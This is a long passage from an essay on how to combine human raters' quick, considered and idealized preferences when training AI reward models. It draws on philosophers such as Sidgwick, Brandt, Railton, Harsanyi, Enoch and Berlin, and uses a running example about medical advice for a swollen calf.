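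A single correction for all answers would be useless for training. Suppose quick raters overrate comforting answers by 0.4 on a five-point scale and rate blunt ones correctly. A correction averaged over equal numbers of both would lower every score by 0.2, leaving comforting answers overrated by 0.4 relative to blunt ones. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so the correction would not change the reward model. Mozer proves that collecting more trusted judgments does not shrink this kind of bias. A separate correction for each type of answer would fix it, but with ten types, each correction would rest on only 50 of the 500 considered judgments.

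*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to the training of a reward model. At each training step, it corrects the gradient, the direction in which the labels move the model's parameters, instead of an average vote. One experiment kept the human choice for 5 percent of the comparisons and used labels from other AI models for the rest. With the human labels alone, the reward model agreed with people on 66 percent of new pairs. Adding uncorrected labels from a weak model lowered agreement to 64 percent. Adding them with an earlier version of the correction raised it to 70 percent, and with the *ABC-Align* version it reached 73 percent.

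Their version does better partly because it accepts some of the cheap labels' bias in return for less noise. With an unbiased correction, the size of the trusted sample sets a minimum error that extra cheap labels generally can't reduce. A supporter of the procedural view might hesitate to accept that bias, since it would bring back some of the pull toward comforting answers. The method also reached 71 percent when the cheap labels agreed with people only at chance level. The model could hardly have learned what people prefer from such poor labels, so some of the method's advantage probably has another source. Because the trusted labels were ordinary human choices, the experiment doesn't test whether considered judgments can correct quick ones.

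### Who answers the second time

The correction works only if the raters who give considered judgments change their minds about as much as the rest would. Mozer calls the equivalent condition for predictions the most critical assumption behind the method. Suppose 40 percent of the invited raters read the page and return the next day, and their votes move by 20 points. If the others' votes would have moved by only 5, the average change across all invited raters would be 11 points, and a developer who applied the 20-point change to everyone would overcorrect by 9.

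Raters may drop out as the burden grows. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, note that continuous surveys tire people and interrupt their work. They built a browser extension that asks for a second rating only after a relevant event, such as a booking confirmation arriving after a chat about travel. Over two weeks with eight participants, the extension captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a follow-up rating. Some of the other 111 may have led to no event that the extension could detect, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Still, a design meant to reduce the burden on raters left most conversations without a considered judgment, and conversations that lead to a booking probably differ from those that don't.

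Developers can reduce the problem by choosing the sample at random and paying people to finish, which is easier with hired raters than with the users who have the swollen leg. They can also reweight those who finish so that their quick votes match the whole sample's, but this won't help if people who are more willing to return are also more willing to change their minds. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to collect informed judgments where quick ones are most likely to be wrong. A developer could then ask for second opinions on medical answers but not on most birthday poems.

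Even if everyone returned, informed raters would no longer resemble the users who will read the answers. How much this matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters play. If their votes are evidence about clots, the difference is an advantage. If they hold authority, a developer can choose a representative group first and then inform it, as organizers of deliberative polls do. The difference is most troublesome when the developer wants to know how an answer will come across. A rater who has just read about clots understands B's warning and may not notice that its wording would confuse someone who hasn't. To find that out, the developer still needs the quick reaction of a person who knows nothing about clots.

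## The view that training should aim at idealized preferences

Informing raters only helps so much, because reading a page on clots won't give a rater a doctor's training. A more ambitious view is that the developer should estimate the rater's idealized preference and train on that. Since long before AI, philosophers and economists have wanted to define what is good for a person by her own desires, excluding those that rest on mistakes.

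### Desires that survive better information

Thomas Hobbes defined good as whatever a person desires. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick replies that people want things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. They foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance. He therefore tries defining a person's good on the whole as what that person would desire now if they could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of every course open to them.

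The word "now" matters because Sidgwick doesn't accept a lack of later regret as proof that someone chose well. A bad choice can change what a person wants so that he lives and dies as "a contented pig". Kanwal and Tran's limits on how far an AI may shift a user's preferences address the same worry. Sidgwick found the definition intelligible, but thought it closer to common sense to add that people rationally ought to pursue their good.

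Richard Brandt turned Sidgwick's act of imagination into something like a treatment. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available facts to mind, with nobody praising or blaming her. This is meant to remove desires that depend on false beliefs or on an untypical experience. A rater who dislikes any answer that mentions doctors because of one frightening visit at age six might lose that dislike. Brandt wanted a test that relied on facts and logic alone, without a value judgment about which desires are good. In a passage that Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper correctly objects that "would actually"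 still describes something that hasn't happened, though a developer could at least try Brandt's treatment on a few volunteers.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead imagines an adviser. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. The adviser, "Lonnie-Plus", is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body, mind and circumstances and no faults of reasoning. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the adviser wants *for Lonnie* because the adviser would want different things for himself. A fully informed person doesn't need an explanation of dehydration, or of blood clots, but he may well want his ignorant self to have one. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and that the adviser's approval is only a response to those facts.

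As Skelton explains in the encyclopedia entry *Griffin, James Patrick*, James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) counts desires that a person forms by appreciating the nature of what she desires. She must avoid logical errors and know the relevant facts, though not necessarily all of them. But Griffin also says that anyone who sees no value in accomplishment lacks understanding, and Skelton objects that this leaves too little room for people to differ. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* describes a similar problem, using the example of a person whose great aim is to count blades of grass. A theorist can rule this desire out by making "informed" stricter, but then whether a desire counts depends mostly on the quality of its object rather than on the fact that somebody wants it.

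The economist John Harsanyi gives the version of this view closest to the problem of combining many people's judgments. He separates *manifest preferences* from *true preferences*. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotions. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi argues that social decisions should count only true preferences. He accepts that a person can want what is bad for him, but thinks this makes sense only if the want conflicts with what that person prefers "at some deeper level".

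A later paper, Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, has an example much like the calf. Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that would not work against it. He would ask for the right one if he knew the medical facts, so Harsanyi counts that as his preference. Harsanyi is less willing to overrule people when no such fact is in dispute. He thinks whether a dying patient should take strong painkillers depends on the patient's own careful judgment, and cites Freud, who refused them because he preferred to think clearly in torment. He also admits that informed preferences are "theoretical constructs", which nobody can observe directly.

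### When full information favours the wrong answer

These theories concern a person's own good, so they apply most directly to the user with the swollen calf. Suppose she has only strained a muscle. Brandt would give her the facts available that day. Nobody has scanned her leg, so she would know that a clot is possible and what it could do to her. After dwelling on that, she would presumably want answer B. Railton's adviser knows everything about her body, including that there is no clot, and would want her to read answer A, which happens to be right and spares her a day of worry and a trip to the doctor.

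| What is wrong with the leg | Answer favoured under Brandt's test | Answer favoured by Railton's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A clot | B | B |
| A strain | B | A |

Training on the last column could make the model worse. Suppose that of 100 users who send this message, 90 have a strain and 10 have a clot. Their advisers favour A by 90 to 10, and a reward model fitted to those verdicts would score A 2.20 above B. The raters' original seven-to-three split produced a gap of only 0.85. Replacing the raters' ignorant votes with perfectly informed ones would therefore make the model reassure people with clots even more readily.

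Railton was not designing a training method, and the developer could instead ask his advisers which answer the model should give to everyone who sends this message. The ten people with clots have far more at stake, so B would probably win. But the Bradley-Terry formula counts choices and ignores how much depends on them. The simpler remedy is to limit the idealized rater to what someone could have known when the model answered, as Brandt does. The philosopher Don Loeb objects that tying a person's good to the science of her day makes it implausibly relative. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the passage. Loeb's objection is a fair complaint about a theory of well-being, but it has less force against a standard for answers, since no one could have used unknown facts to write a better answer.

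### Correcting mistakes and excluding malice

As Gabriel noted, information will not remove every harmful preference. A rater may enjoy an answer that mocks a disabled user while fully understanding how much it hurts the user.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from the problem that if we count only how much satisfaction people get, we treat a starving person's gain from a meal and a sadist's gain from his sadism as the same kind of thing. The usual remedy is to give the victim rights. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, and he argues that theorists should first see whether dirty preferences can be laundered. They hesitate because they usually treat a preference as a bare ranking of outcomes and never ask what lies behind it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, calls Goodin's device an "input filter", meaning that whoever adds up the preferences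 refuses to count certain classes of them.

People use "laundering" both for correcting mistaken preferences and for excluding antisocial ones, but the two need different justifications. Harsanyi does both. He first replaces manifest preferences with true ones, and can justify this to the person by saying that she would choose differently if she knew more. He then excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He grants that these may be someone's true preferences, so he can't give the same justification. He argues instead that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill toward others, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

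Railton's account of what is good for a person includes cruel desires. He writes that some people may be made in such a way that they need unappetizing things to flourish, and he would rather call such desires immoral than pretend that satisfying them never benefits anyone. A developer can agree with Railton and still refuse to train on such desires.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would go much further and ignore all *external* preferences, even kindly ones. As Chang explains, an external preference is about what other people should get, while a *personal* preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. A white applicant may favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is personal, or because he despises Black people, which is external. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes a person's prospects depend on how much others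 like or respect her, which he called a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang thinks the phrase "double counting" already assumes that these preferences shouldn't count, and he puts more weight on their content, since many of them deny others the equal concern that everyone is supposed to receive under utilitarianism.

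Dworkin's rule might leave very few votes for AI training to use. Hired raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so nearly all their preferences are external. If 55 of 100 raters want a model to refuse questions about contraception, and 50 of those would never ask one, the rule removes those 50 votes. It also removes the vote of anyone among the other 45 whose only reason for wanting an answer is to help other people. Harsanyi's narrower list suits this setting better, although somebody then has to decide which votes are malicious, and they can't tell a rater's motive from a click.

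Giving malicious votes less weight would not be enough. Chang notes that if each malicious vote counts for anything, a large enough majority can still outweigh any harm to a small group. Simple majority voting is worse in this respect, because 51 mildly prejudiced raters out of 100 are enough to win.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a future superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's idealized preference, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. If someone asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is in it, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful AI gives him box B. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition goes beyond Railton's account, which idealizes each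 person separately.

The AI would look for agreement among these extrapolated wishes rather than average them. Yudkowsky says it should track *spread*, which is how uncertain it is about what a person would wish, *muddle*, which is how far her wishes conflict with each other, and *distance*, which is how hard the result would be for her present self to understand. A strong, clear wish counts for more than a vague one, so a firm 10 percent of humanity might block a muddled 60 percent. Stopping the AI from doing something should also take less agreement than making it act.

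In the calf case, the seven raters who chose A presumably wanted the user's leg to be all right, just as the man with the boxes wanted the diamond. With more knowledge they would probably join the three who chose B, so the raters' wishes would cohere. But the raters might still disagree about whether an AI should advise people about symptoms at all. Yudkowsky's AI would then take no action on the matter. A chatbot's developer doesn't have that option, because declining to answer is what the raters who oppose such advice want. The proposal also doesn't tell the developer how to work out the extrapolated wishes, since Yudkowsky left that to the superintelligence.

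### Whether there is one idealized preference to find

A developer can estimate an idealized preference only if there is a definite preference to estimate. In a 1988 critique of Brandt, J. David Velleman questioned whether there is. People learn facts in some form, such as words, figures or pictures, and their responses depend on the form. Brandt asks for vividness, but a photograph of a leg with a clot is vivid, and so is a film of an anxious woman with a strained muscle waiting all night in an emergency department. Someone who sees the photograph may favour B more strongly than someone who sees the film, even if both know the same facts.

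The order of a rater's experiences can matter as well. Suppose her support for warning people is measured from 0 to 1 and begins at 0.5. A week with clot patients moves it halfway toward 1, and a week with people who had needless scares moves it halfway toward 0. If she meets the clot patients first, her support goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she meets them second, it goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. She has had both experiences either way, but her support ends below 0.5 in the first case and above it in the second. If each experience added or subtracted a fixed amount, the order would make no difference. So whether her idealized preference is definite depends partly on how people's minds change.

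Railton acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote and offers two reasons for hope. First, people can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more fact, and many such steps might eventually show what the adviser would desire. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". Second, people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying all of an adviser's beliefs might determine most of what he wants. But people with similar beliefs often share an upbringing too, and this may explain their similar desires, which weakens the second reason.

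*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) raises a problem about comparing whole lives. To judge a life properly, the adviser may need to know what it is like from the inside. In one version, he lives through the possible lives one after another, but then he comes to each with memories that the real person would not have. A first love, for example, would feel different to someone who remembered forty others. In another version, he forgets each life before starting the next. He then judges each life without those memories, but from a different standpoint each time, so the account still needs a way to combine his verdicts.

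Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single standpoint could do this. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, only someone who is already a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no character of his own on which to base a preference.

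This worry is remote for most rating tasks, since a rater can compare two answers about a calf without having lived two different lives. It becomes serious when a user asks a model whether to leave a religious community, or relies on it for company for years and slowly loses interest in other people. In such cases the model's answers help to change the user, and therefore how the user later judges those answers.

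Even a fully informed counterpart who reaches a definite verdict may be the wrong person to judge someone's good. Loeb argued in 1995 that the counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why his wishes should matter to her good. Rosati makes a related point about a person who freely tells her friends their faults. Her counterpart must feel the friends' discomfort to know all the facts, and so he cares about it. If she lacks that empathy, his advice may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate.

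Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, applies this to things people value for their own sake. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know there is a music festival nearby. If his adviser recommends it because David already loves music, the advice depends on David's present tastes, but Railton wanted what is good for a person to be independent of their state of mind. If the adviser loves music only because he has become fully informed, David may feel nothing for it and have no reason to go. The advice about fluids doesn't have this problem, because Lonnie already wants to feel better. Most of Brandt's and Harsanyi's corrections are also safest when a person has a goal and is wrong about how to reach it.

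### Many ways to idealize and none privileged

Carlsmith goes further in *On the limits of idealized values*. He finds it plausible that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value, but he doubts that any one procedure for producing these versions has special authority. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This version insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but cannot explain why in terms that the present Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether this version has seen something precious or has simply gone wrong.

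A defender of this view may not be able to pick the right procedure from the facts alone. Carlsmith accepts that information removes one kind of error. For example, a man who loves a robot dog because he thinks it is conscious would stop if he knew the truth. But people mostly want idealization to help with conflicts among their values, and more facts may not settle those. A rater with a doctor's knowledge may still be torn between honesty and kindness, and the facts don't determine whether she should resolve this when she is calm or when she is impassioned.

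She could instead use the procedure she favours today, but she may be torn about that too, and it is unclear why her views about procedures should override everything else she cares about. This option also implies that she can't be wrong about the procedure. If she asks which procedure she would favour once idealized, her reasoning is circular, because she needs an idealization procedure to find out. Checking that her idealized self approves of the procedure hardly helps, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips can sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

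Carlsmith doesn't find a natural stopping point either. If a person's values are whatever ten copies of her would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, it is unclear why the process shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years instead. David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize at all if there is no independent truth for the better-informed self to track. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose to treat the results of some process as authoritative, but that no hypothetical self can make that choice for them. A developer who specifies a "fully informed, calm and empathetic" rater has made such a choice on the rater's behalf.

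### What defenders can keep

Several replies reject the demand for a complete and perfect ranking. Gwern argues that Sobel's objections assume the ideal judge must never err, and that no moral theory could meet that standard. According to Gwern, Stephen Campbell argues that rough comparisons are enough, as they are when people choose between flavours of ice cream, and Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can know enough about a life without living it. One reader of Gwern's summary compares an idealized preference to baldness, a concept that is useful despite borderline cases. Railton says that an adviser may find several options equally good, in which case a person's good is plural but not defective.

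Carlsmith allows that a person's idealized selves might differ but still agree on a lot. For example, few of them would want to eat bricks, and most might be better guides than her present self. A developer could therefore estimate each preference under several presentations, orders and accounts of ideal conditions, and train only where the estimates agree. In the calf case, the estimates would probably agree that the reply should mention a clot. They might disagree about how alarming the reply should sound, and the developer would then have no idealized preference to train on for that point.

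Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a less ambitious form of the approach. He distinguishes *actual* preferences, *informed* preferences, which people "are able to form" from accurate information and considered judgment, and *ideal* preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He classifies Harsanyi's true preferences as ideal. Fumagalli calls ideal theories untenable but holds that the objections of Loeb, Sobel and Rosati do not directly apply to informed ones. Norlin had already argued, similarly, that Rosati's arguments concern a person who knows everything about her options, not one who knows what she is capable of knowing.

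Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden say that nobody can reconstruct even informed preferences without imagining a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli answers with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. One option is clearly better for someone if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice varies with features of the situation that should not matter, such as screen layout, the method can't determine which option is better for her. It disregards a choice only when it is a demonstrable mistake, meaning that she misunderstands an option in a way that conflicts with information available to her and would choose differently if she understood it. Under this method, a developer could set aside a vote for A from a rater who thinks a long flight can't cause a clot, but would have to keep a vote for A from a rater who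 knows it can and still finds B too frightening.

Bernheim concedes that the method cannot decide much when people's choices vary a lot. Fumagalli replies that inconsistency is rarely so widespread, and that where it exists an analyst can often still find a range. If a rater's scores for a reply run from 60 to 75 depending on how the screen presents it, the developer can use that range instead of inventing a precise true score. Fumagalli's reply may be too hopeful for ratings of AI answers, because many of the choices that people reversed in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment would be indeterminate under Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

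Fumagalli defends informed preferences mainly as an account of one person's welfare. He leaves aside how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, which a reward model does whenever raters disagree. People can actually form the informed preferences he describes, so a developer can often learn them by informing some raters and asking what they prefer, as the procedural view recommends.

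## The view that idealization replaces the raters' values with the designer's

Critics say idealization lets designers, the people who set up the rating process, pass off their own values as the raters'. Even the informed rater Fumagalli describes relies on a page about blood clots that somebody else wrote. If the designer instead estimates what she would choose with a doctor's knowledge, she reads nothing, and the designer decides how that knowledge would affect her vote.

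### The argument in steps

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must choose what information the idealized rater has, how she receives it, how long she thinks, and which of her beliefs and reactions count as errors.
2. The result depends on those choices.
3. The raters do not make them.
4. So the designers' choices help decide the result.

Somebody does have to choose, even if the idealized rater is given every relevant fact. The facts must be presented to her in some form, and Velleman pointed out that the form can change her mind. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, makes a more general point about any AI that takes its values from a group of people. Its designers must decide who belongs to the group, how to measure what each member values and how to combine the answers. They can't make these decisions by asking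 what the group values, because the answer depends on what they decide.

The result depends on the conditions for some questions but not for others. Suppose the designers could show the ten raters one of two accurate pages about the calf. One explains that a clot can travel to the lungs and kill. The other adds that most sore calves are strains and that a worried person may spend a night in an emergency department for nothing. After the first page, five of the seven raters who chose A switch, and B wins by eight to two. After the second, only one switches, and A wins by six to four, so the designers decide the winner by picking a page. But if they ask whether the reply should mention clots at all, nearly all ten raters may say yes after reading either page.

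*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment that shows how much presentation can matter. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't show which figure is mistaken. An economist who wanted the students' "true" valuation would have to choose one way of asking, and that choice would determine the valuation.

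The InstructGPT researchers wrote the raters' instructions and, as Coyne notes, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. But idealization doesn't require researchers to make these choices, and a developer could let raters set the conditions.

The conclusion is also weaker than the charge that designers *replace* the raters' values. A nurse who has patients rest for five minutes before she takes their blood pressure affects the reading, but it is still their blood pressure. Designers replace the raters' values, rather than just influencing the result, if the result would change with the designers' values but not with the raters'. Suppose a rater knows all about clots and still chooses A, because she would accept a small risk to spare many people a frightening night. Her values still affect the result if the designers keep her vote, but if they treat her tolerance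 of risk as an error and correct it, every idealized rater will vote as the designers would. Deciding what counts as an error therefore gives designers more power than deciding what goes on the page.

### How much room designers have

Designers may also choose the conditions that produce the result they want. Baum accepts that several ways of measuring people's values are ethically defensible, and warns that designers could work out which one favours their preferred outcome and adopt it for that reason.

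Suppose a designer can choose among ten defensible sets of conditions, and that answer B would get an average of 45 percent of the votes across them, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the set most favourable to B will give it about 57 percent on average, and the chance that at least one set gives it a majority is about 95 percent. By choosing such a set, the designer could report that informed raters prefer B without misstating a fact or dropping a rater.

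Baum's list of defensible options also provides a reply to the objection. The options include measuring people's current values, measuring their values after they have reflected until their views no longer change, and having the AI extrapolate what they would value if they could reflect as well as it can. A designer who counts clicks at face value has therefore also made a choice on the raters' behalf, so the fact that designers choose the conditions is not enough to condemn idealization.

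It doesn't show that the two methods give designers equal room to influence the result. Suppose a designer who counts immediate votes can choose between only two versions of the instructions, which differ as much as the ten sets of conditions did. Her chance of finding a majority for B then falls to 46 percent.

Immediate votes are more exposed to another kind of interference. Baum describes how outsiders can use propaganda and disinformation to change what people value before anyone measures it. If a rumour that flights can't cause clots spread among raters, it would affect their clicks but not a sound estimate of what they would choose if they knew the facts. Baum also notes that some influence on people's values, such as teaching ethics, is welcome. To tell good influence from bad, designers need an ethical standard that they can't derive from the group's values, since those are what the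 influence changes. So some of the designers' own values will enter the process even if they try to keep them out.

### Enoch's question about why anyone should idealize

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a problem that would remain even if the designers were perfectly impartial. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out the argument before replying to it. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check that her watch battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on her watch. But if the reading on the watch *made* it that time, a watch with a dying battery would also be right, and she would have no such reason to check the battery.

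Many defenders of idealization are subjectivists, who hold that something is good for a person because she wants it. On that view, her wants determine what is good for her, so it is unclear what idealizing them would correct.

Enoch considers four answers. An idealizer might say that better-informed desires are more reliable, but that assumes there is a truth for them to be reliable about. She might say that appealing to idealized desires gives more plausible verdicts. It often does, but Enoch thinks a theory needs some further reason behind it, or the idealizer is merely patching a theory that gave the wrong answers. She might point out that people ordinarily try to imagine their options fully before deciding. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe they are finding out what is valuable. Finally, she might say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and that idealized desire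 is the best replacement for it. Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute this answer, which is a large concession because Brandt and Railton both offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

Part of the calf case resembles the ordinary watch, because whether the user has a clot doesn't depend on what any rater wants. The developer therefore has a clear reason to prefer raters who know about clots. Enoch's question applies to matters like the warmth of the reply. If warmth is good only because people like it, a designer who corrects what they like needs a reason. If her reason is that the corrected result looks better to her, she is using her own standard.

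Sobel answers that the idealizer corrects a person's picture of what she wants. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, but she is wrong about what the real one would be like. Correcting her picture makes sense even if her wants determine what is good for her.

He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can choose these conditions without any view about which flavour should win, and can run the test double-blind. This answers the objection, which Sobel attributes to Arthur Ripstein, that nobody can choose between idealizations without looking at the results.

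Sobel also doubts that theorists chose full information to rig their answers, because it is so hard to tell what a fully informed person would want. That is a fair defence of philosophers, who can't run the procedure, but a developer with a model that predicts informed preferences can try ten sets of conditions and look at each result before choosing a set.

His test gives an honest designer some guidance. She should include whatever helps a rater understand what each answer would be like to receive and act on, but she should not correct a rater's tolerance of risk. The test doesn't settle which of the two pages on clots to use, since each accurately describes part of what may follow. It also favours considered judgments over estimated ones. The ice cream taster learns what the ice cream is like by tasting it, whereas a developer who predicts a rater's vote hasn't given her a more accurate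 picture of anything.

Enoch rejected Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism does call for idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

### A rational agent inside the rater

Sugden's complaint about a hidden rational agent, which Fumagalli tried to answer, comes from his paper with Infante and Lecouteux. They criticize what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has a complete and consistent set of preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, weak will and other faults. (In *'On the Econ within'*, a 2016 reply by Infante, Lecouteux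 and Sugden, they acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.)

Their main example is a cafeteria that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made famous. Customers tend to take whichever food is displayed more prominently, so the manager can't rely on their existing preferences to arrange the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they seem to mean what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

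Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all these powers but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary customer. Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each will taste and affect his health, but this may not settle which is better overall. He still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and he would break no rule of reasoning by acting on it. If he did, his choices would also depend on the display, and the manager couldn't use them to decide how to arrange it.

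A defender could argue that a rational person must have a preference between any two options. Infante and colleagues answer that SuperReasoner might then have to invent one arbitrarily, and that it would be hard to claim Joe had that preference all along.

This matters for training because a reward model scores every answer. Suppose a rater with a doctor's knowledge finds a gentle warning and a blunt one equally defensible, and picks whichever she reads first. The designers could record a tie. They could leave the pair out, in which case the reward model will score both answers by what it learned from other pairs. Or they could ask an AI to predict which warning she "really" prefers. She has no such preference, so the AI's choice will come from its own training and instructions.

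A designer's standard can also enter through a formula. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but his answers conflict. The doctor fits a model of how people actually choose, with numbers for how the patient distorts probabilities and for how much more he minds losses than he values gains. The doctor then replaces these numbers with the values that expected utility theory requires, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. The economists regard the patient's stronger reaction to losses as a bias, but the patient might have said that losing the use of his hands really would be worse for him than never having had it.

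Even when someone's preferences clearly conflict, consistency doesn't determine which one to change. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that show this. In the first, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 pays $2.5 million with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with probability 0.11, and Gamble 4 pays $2.5 million with probability 0.10. Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

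Set the value of nothing to 0, the value of $500,000 to 1 and the value of $2.5 million to *v*. Under expected utility theory, the two preferences require

$$1 > 0.10v + 0.89 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10v > 0.11$$

so *v* must be both below and above 1.1. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms rule this out, found that he had made the same two choices himself. He thought the gambles over until he was satisfied that his axioms were right. The unconscious patient can't do that, so the doctor does the correcting for him. The theory also allows either correction, since a consistent person may prefer Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

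*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This defense does not assume an inner agent, but a designer who relied on coherence alone would still have to decide which of Savage's choices to change.

### Ruling people in the name of their real selves

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, gives the political version of the objection. He begins with the harmless wish to be one's own master. A person notices that one part of herself plans ahead while another gives in to impulse, and she comes to think of the planning part as her real self. Others then claim to know what her real self wants, sometimes identifying that self with a church or a nation, and overrule her on its behalf.

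Berlin accepts that coercing someone for her own good may occasionally benefit her. He objects to the claim that, because it is good for her, she has chosen it and nobody is coercing her. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if she were different with what she actually chooses.

A developer who trains on answer B can say that B is better and that the raters would probably agree if they knew about clots. Berlin's argument leaves that prediction alone. The developer goes wrong if it announces that its raters prefer B, because seven out of ten did not. Berlin was thinking of governments that bully and torture people, and nobody coerces a rater by training on an answer she rejected. What carries over is his complaint about the false report. (Excluding malicious votes, the other practice that people call preference laundering, avoids this complaint if the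 developer admits that it is overruling those raters.)

How serious the false report is depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. Designers may overrule raters who only extend the designers' view, or whose votes are outweighed by better evidence, as long as the designers disclose it. The problem arises when raters are supposed to have authority.

Suppose a developer asks 100 representative people whether AI should advise users about symptoms, and promises to follow their decision. They vote 60 to 40 against. The designers then estimate that the group would vote 55 to 45 in favour if it knew how accurate the model was and had no exaggerated fear of machines. The developer allows the advice and announces that the informed public supports it. Correcting beliefs about accuracy may be reasonable. But the designers also decided how much of the fear was exaggerated, and a different judgment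 might have reversed the result. They chose the raters for their authority, then used that authority to support their own view.

Coyne calls it *misattribution* when a developer's public account of the raters' role doesn't match the process it uses. He discusses screening and training raters, but idealizing their votes carries the same danger. He describes "responsibility laundering", in which a company appears to hand some of the responsibility for harm to others while keeping most of the control. If the symptom advice injures someone, the developer in this example could blame a public that voted against giving it.

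### Ways to limit the designers' part

A representative group could choose the conditions. Coyne compares designers who leave raters alone to a government that sets up an independent agency, and a developer could delegate the choice of information and thinking time in the same way. The premise that raters do not choose the conditions would then be false. Delegation would also answer much of Berlin's complaint, because a person who asks others to follow her rested and informed judgment has authorized them to do so. It would even partly answer Enoch, since the reason for idealizing would be something that person actually wants.

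Letting raters choose the conditions doesn't help with SuperReasoner, who may have no settled preference under any conditions. Raters who know what is at stake may vote strategically. For example, the seven who like answer A could choose the page that describes wasted nights in hospital. Raters should therefore choose the conditions before they see any answers, though someone still has to decide which conditions they can choose from.

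Designers could instead correct only factual errors. Infante and colleagues describe a method by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, who infer a person's beliefs from the bets he accepts, compare those beliefs with actual frequencies, and work out what he would have chosen with the same preferences but correct beliefs.

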